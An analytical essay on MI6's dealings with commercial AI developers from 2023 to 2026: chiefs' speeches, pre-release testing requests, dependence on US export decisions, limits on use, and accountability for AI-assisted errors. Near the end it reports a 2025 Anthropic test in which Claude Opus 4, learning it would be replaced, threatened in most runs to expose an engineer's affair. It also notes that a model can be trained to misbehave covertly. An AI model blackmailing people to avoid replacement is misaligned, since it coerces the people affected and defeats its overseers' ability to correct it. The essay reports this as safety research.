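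RP complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies. According to the complaint, the vetting officer had asked for referees, but none of them reported being contacted. They included senior civil servants and former police colleagues. The government would not discuss the case, but said that vetting staff routinely contact referees. RP had sold a home of 23 years to take the job, despite advice not to make commitments before the final offer.

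RP also alleged that strangers had tried to break into several of RP's online accounts within weeks of the interview, and had succeeded with an email account. RP said that the accounts were in different names and that only the vetting interview and form had linked them, and asked the tribunal to investigate whether the Foreign Office, or someone acting for it, was responsible. The timing is suspicious but weak evidence of who did it. RP traced some of the attempts to internet addresses in Russia, Vietnam and the United States, but these don't identify the attackers, because hackers routinely work through other people's computers. RP also said the email account lacked two-factor authentication, the extra check that stops someone who has only the password.

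The complaint about the missing reasons is stronger, because judges have ruled on a similar case. Eric Kind lost his clearance for a job at the watchdog that oversees the agencies' surveillance after MI5 objected to him. The judges found that national security had not prevented the vetting officer from telling Kind what the concerns were so that he could answer them. Kind at least knew who had objected, while RP did not know whether there was any adverse information. But a secret service may sometimes have to refuse someone for a reason it cannot reveal.

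RP wrote to Moore in November 2024 to ask why MI6 had refused clearance without speaking to the referees, and reported getting no reply. RP then asked the tribunal to award compensation and to set the refusal aside so that it would not stay on RP's record. The tribunal acknowledged the complaint on 15 January 2025.

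## MI6 and commercial AI developers, 2023 to 2026

In 2021 Moore spoke of AI mainly as something Britain's adversaries were investing in. In July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told an audience in Prague how MI6 officers were using AI.

### Moore's account of AI at MI6

Moore said in Prague that officers used AI to "augment – but not replace" their own judgement about how people might act. They also combined it with bulk data to find and disrupt the flow of weapons to Russia for the war in Ukraine. He did not explain how. In a hypothetical case, a trading company in a third country orders a thousand navigation chips. The order means little by itself, but a software search of millions of shipping and company records might show that the company is three weeks old and shares an address with a Russian arms buyer. An MI6 officer could then look for someone at the company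 willing to talk.

Moore expected AI to make agents more valuable. He argued that once every government has machines that can read everything public, the secrets those machines can't reach will be worth more. This is true, but MI6 still has to meet its agents safely, and the same technology helps hostile states identify the people involved. Moore also allowed that digital tools might one day predict human behaviour better than people can. A machine would then be the better judge of whom to approach, which has always been a large part of an officer's skill. Moore answered that people confide in other people, which is a good reason for an officer to meet the agent, but not for the officer to choose the agent.

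Moore counted British industry as an advantage, saying that Britain had more technology companies, leading universities and research centres in one place than anywhere else in Europe. But the United States and China still dominate AI development, according to the London think tank Chatham House (2026), so MI6 has to look abroad for most of the leading models.

A year later, Moore and Bill Burns, then director of the CIA, gave the fullest list of uses in a Financial Times article, *Intelligence partnership helps the US and UK stay ahead* (Burns and Moore, 2024). They said that their services used generative AI to summarise material, come up with ideas and find key information in "a sea of data". The services were also training AI to "red team" their own operations, which means attacking them in rehearsal to find the weak points. For example, MI6 could give such a system everything a hostile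 service could see about Anna Reed and ask it what looks wrong. If it finds that all her supposed colleagues joined social media in the same spring, MI6 can repair the story before she flies. Red teaming may be the most useful item on the list for an agent's safety, but it is also one of the hardest to hand to an outside company, because the test material is exactly what an enemy would want.

Burns and Moore said that neither service could keep its technological lead on its own, and that they were working with the most innovative companies in the US, Britain and elsewhere. But they wrote as "we", so it is unclear which uses of AI were MI6's and which were the CIA's. They also didn't name any companies, so MI6's generative AI might have come from a commercial AI developer, a defence contractor, or its own engineers adapting a model that anyone can download.

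Moore (2024), in *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, Chief of SIS, 29 November 2024*, said in Paris that MI6 and its French counterpart, the DGSE, had shared their AI strategies. MI6 therefore had an AI strategy by then, though it has not published one. In his last speech as C, in Istanbul in September 2025, Moore mentioned that week's technology partnership between Britain and the United States, but again named no AI developer. The Strategist's *MI6 chief’s farewell tells us how an ancient craft continues to evolve* took him to mean that tools such as the Silent Courier portal depend on good relationships with private companies. That may be true, but Moore did not say who built the portal.

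### Moore after MI6

Moore does not appear to have taken a post with a technology company, whereas Younger had joined the board of an intelligence company within a year of retiring. WestExec's *Sir Richard Moore* lists Moore as a principal at WestExec and a senior adviser at Teneo, both consultancies, and as a strategist for the investment firm Sixth Street. He also sits on an advisory council of Bank of America. Neither WestExec's profile nor Teneo's *Sir Richard Moore* names the clients he advises, so they could include an AI developer. Both profiles, which advertise his services, credit him in identical words with strengthening MI6's collaboration with "private-sector technology leaders", but neither gives examples.

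In February 2026 Moore spoke at an American university about the "astonishing pace" of technological change, according to Vanderbilt University's *Sir Richard Moore on Alliances, Intelligence* (2026). That month he also discussed AI and intelligence work on a podcast from The Cipher Brief (2026), a security news outlet.

At a conference for risk managers later in 2026, Moore called for AI development to be held back while governments and businesses dealt with models, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, that can act like extremely capable hackers. He said OpenAI was also "in this space" and that Chinese models would be too. *Risk.net* reported his remarks under the headline *Former MI6 chief urges AI slowdown*.

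In 2021 Moore aimed to innovate faster than Britain's adversaries, which is hard to do while slowing down. The two positions are compatible if the slowdown also covers China, or if it is short and defenders use it to repair their systems. Moore asked only to slow things down "just enough". But his remark about Chinese models is the best argument against a slowdown that only Western companies observe.

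### Metreweli and "the labs"

Blaise Metreweli had spent four years as Q before she became C, and Moore credited her with shaping MI6's approach to AI. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*, Metreweli (2025) repeated much of what Moore had said. She said that AI would "augment, not replace" human skills, and that partnerships with HMGCC, the investment fund and the wider technology industry would matter more because no organisation could prevail alone.

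Metreweli also said that control over advanced technologies was passing from states to corporations, and sometimes to individuals. Moore had treated the industry's size mainly as a reason to ask for its help, but she treated it as a change in who holds power, which a foreign intelligence service exists to understand. If a company's decision to release a model can do as much harm as a state's decision to launch a cyber attack, ministers will want to know about it beforehand. Metreweli did not suggest that MI6 should spy on its partners, but she described them as much more than suppliers.

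Metreweli also wanted every officer to be as comfortable with code as with human sources, and as fluent in the programming language Python as in foreign languages. MI6 officers used to leave such skills to the technical branch. Training existing officers would at least spare MI6 another round of vetting, and officers who understand software are better able to question an AI system's output.

A year later, on 5 December 2026, Metreweli spoke at the Doha Forum, an international conference in Qatar. According to the Associated Press report *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (ABC News, 2026), she said that MI6 was an early adopter of AI and took part in debates about safety and sovereignty. She also said "we're with the labs", meaning the developers of advanced AI, and that this gave MI6 "an unusual and privileged view" of the promise and the danger. *MI6 chief asks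 AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that MI6 works with the labs and with American and industry partners.

Metreweli's phrase "with the labs" is the plainest public statement by a chief of MI6 that the service deals with AI developers, but it is vague. It could mean that officers attend briefings, test unreleased models, or run a developer's best system on secret files. She did not say which she meant, and these activities would carry very different risks.

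She asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release, to put defenders first when a model has serious offensive capabilities, and to keep a human at the decision point as systems become more autonomous (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*).

She argued for early testing because "released models cannot be recalled". This is true of open-weight models, which people download and run on their own computers. If a tester finds a month after release that such a model can help someone make a chemical weapon, the developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who kept the old one can still use it. A developer that runs its model only on its own computers can withdraw it but cannot undo what users have already done.

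Putting defenders first might mean letting a hospital's software supplier use a new model to search for flaws a few weeks before the public can use it. MI6, which Metreweli leads, has mixed interests here. It is a partner in the National Cyber Force, which carries out cyberattacks, and repairing a flaw to protect a hospital also stops spies from using it against others who run the same software. Her request deserves more credit for that reason, provided MI6 also puts defenders first when it learns of a flaw early.

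Moore had argued that MI6 must open up to companies. His successor asked the companies themselves to be more open with outsiders, though she has no power to make them. She told the forum that regulation would lag behind the technology and that people should not "wait to be compelled". Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026) noted that she announced no agreement or timetable for the crisis hotlines she proposed with China. Her list of things to agree on was new, but Moore had already hoped in Prague for global coordination on AI and had spoken approvingly of some principles in China's draft rules.

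Some outside scrutiny already exists. According to Lin, in October 2026 Anthropic let six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, see roughly as much as the company's own staff who assess risk. METR does not need Anthropic's permission to publish what it finds, but Anthropic can make it withhold some information, such as customer data and details of how a model is built. The arrangement is sensible, but Anthropic offered it voluntarily and could presumably decline to repeat it.

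Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, would be an obvious candidate for such work. Constantin reported Metreweli as saying that the institute receives 0.004 per cent of global AI spending. Most of that spending goes on chips and data centres, and testing a model costs far less than building one, so the shortfall is smaller than the figure suggests. Still, a small institute cannot test every important model from two continents in the weeks before release.

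### Dependence on American developers

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, as Lawfare recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The US government had shown that it could cut off British users from a leading AI model at very short notice.

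British users almost certainly lost access, since they would have been cut off under either of the following descriptions of the measure. The Brennan Center (2026), an American law and policy institute, described it as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it as the end of public access to Fable. Whether MI6 used the models or had an exemption is not public.

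Suppose MI6 was using Fable to check Anna Reed's cover story in the week before her flight. On 12 June her team would have had to go back to an older model, which might miss something, or postpone the trip. Neither would be a disaster, but losing a model would do more damage if MI6 had built dozens of tools around it or was in the middle of a crisis.

How Washington acted may worry an ally more than the interruption itself. Rozenshtein, a law professor writing for Lawfare, called the order a "standardless export letter" based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts. MI6 can plan around a strict rule, but not around decisions that depend on such conflicts. Washington later adopted a framework for advanced models that *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, called "voluntary" in name only. The administration reportedly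 finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it, so British officials would have trouble finding out what the rules were.

MI6 can buy from several developers, which protects it if one company fails or raises its prices, but protects it less against US government decisions when the companies are all American. In late June 2026, while Anthropic's models were still withdrawn, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be limited to a small set of US companies at the US government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

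Another argument is that Britain is too close an ally for Washington to cut off its spies. Burns and Moore wrote that neither service had more trusted partners, and MI6 already depends on American intelligence in many other ways. If the CIA wanted MI6 to keep a model, it could probably help arrange an exemption. This is a fair answer to the worst case, in which MI6 loses the model altogether. But MI6 would then need permission to use one of its own tools, and might hesitate to use it in an operation Washington disliked.

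Britain could also try to build a leading model of its own. Chatham House lists the pursuit of "sovereign AI", meaning AI under a country's own control, among the trends reshaping the AI race. It attributes the wider push to rising geopolitical tension, the growth of AI with military uses and worry about dependence. Metreweli (2026), in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, was wary of countries "throwing up walls around sovereign capability" when they depend on one another more than ever. Cost is the greater obstacle for Britain, since the American companies spend far more than the budgets of all its intelligence agencies.

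A cheaper form of independence is to keep a good open-weight model on British computers, where nobody abroad can switch it off. Metreweli described the inability to recall such models as a danger, but it protects a customer who fears losing access. She also said that Chinese labs were at the cutting edge of open-weight development, but MI6 would be reckless to put a Chinese model near an agent's file without very thorough checks, because a developer can train a model to misbehave in ways that are hard to find. Google and Meta have released open models too, and one of those would be a reasonable reserve, even if somewhat weaker. MI6 could then rent the best American model for ordinary work and accept that it may occasionally lose access.

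### Limits on use

A developer can also restrict how customers use its model. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traced Anthropic's quarrel with the US government to the company's attempt to insist on some safeguards for the military use of Claude. The government then called Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that marks a supplier as a danger to its customers. In June 2026 the company was still fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court, according to Rozenshtein. The commentator suspected that the June withdrawal had more to do with this feud than with fear of the model. That is a guess about motive, and the hacking abilities of such models were a real concern, but British users may have lost access partly because of a dispute that did not involve Britain.

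MI6 could run into similar limits, because much of its lawful work looks like fraud. To create Anna Reed, it has to invent a person, give her false colleagues and convince strangers that she is real. A sensible developer would not want the public to use its model for this, so the model may also refuse MI6 unless the developer makes an exception.

The argument against such limits is democratic. Parliament has decided by law what MI6 may do and ministers answer for it, while the boards of AI companies are unelected. It is therefore odd for a firm in San Francisco to be able to block an operation that a minister has authorised.

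A company is free to choose what it sells, and it may know something about its product that the customer does not. A developer that says its model is too unreliable to pick targets is giving technical advice as well as a moral opinion. Limits on use may also protect the public when a government stretches the law. MI6 can reasonably insist on knowing the terms before it builds anything around a model, and can go elsewhere if they don't suit it. It has less bargaining power than the Pentagon, a far larger customer that still ended up in court.

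In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model when "third-party assessment" finds unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His proposal is close to Metreweli's request for independent testing, except that it would let the government act on the results.

### Who answers for a mistake

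A strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The American targeting system reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). Press reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, so the strike is not known to have been a failure of Claude.

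Amodei's ignorance is understandable, because a military customer has good reason to keep its targets secret from a supplier. But the developer then cannot find out whether there was an error, or learn from it.

Other people act on MI6's intelligence, so an error in it could lead them to bomb a school. Suppose an agent reports that soldiers used a building last year but may since have left. An AI system summarises forty such reports for a busy officer and leaves out the possibility that the soldiers have left. The officer passes on the summary, and someone treats the building as a barracks. MI6 has the reports and the summary, but may not be able to tell why the model made the omission. The developer knows much more about the model, but has never seen the reports.

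Metreweli wants people, not software, to be accountable for high-stakes decisions, according to Europeans TODAY. This makes clear whom to blame for errors and gives officers a strong reason to check the AI's work. It does less to prevent errors, because an officer who sees only an AI summary cannot tell what it omits. Officers need the time and the habit to read the original reports, at least when someone's life depends on them, and that uses some of the time the AI saved.

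An AI system with access to secret files might also use them for blackmail. In a 2025 test that Lin describes, Anthropic's researchers let Claude Opus 4 read the emails of a fictional company, and it learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In most runs it threatened to expose the affair. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave blackmail as a last resort, so MI6 cannot infer from the result how often a model would do this in ordinary work. But MI6's files contain more dangerous secrets than an affair, and a prudent service would not let one system both read them and send messages outside the service.

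MI6 could close some of the gap between customer and developer by keeping a full record of its officers' prompts and the model's outputs. After a serious error, it could let a few of the developer's staff with British security clearance examine the record. Independent testers with clearance could do the same, much as METR's researchers work inside Anthropic and leave certain details out of what they publish. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who oversees the British agencies' use of surveillance powers, can already require MI6 staff to hand over documents. The commissioner could therefore inspect the record, but would probably still need the developer's help to understand why the model failed.
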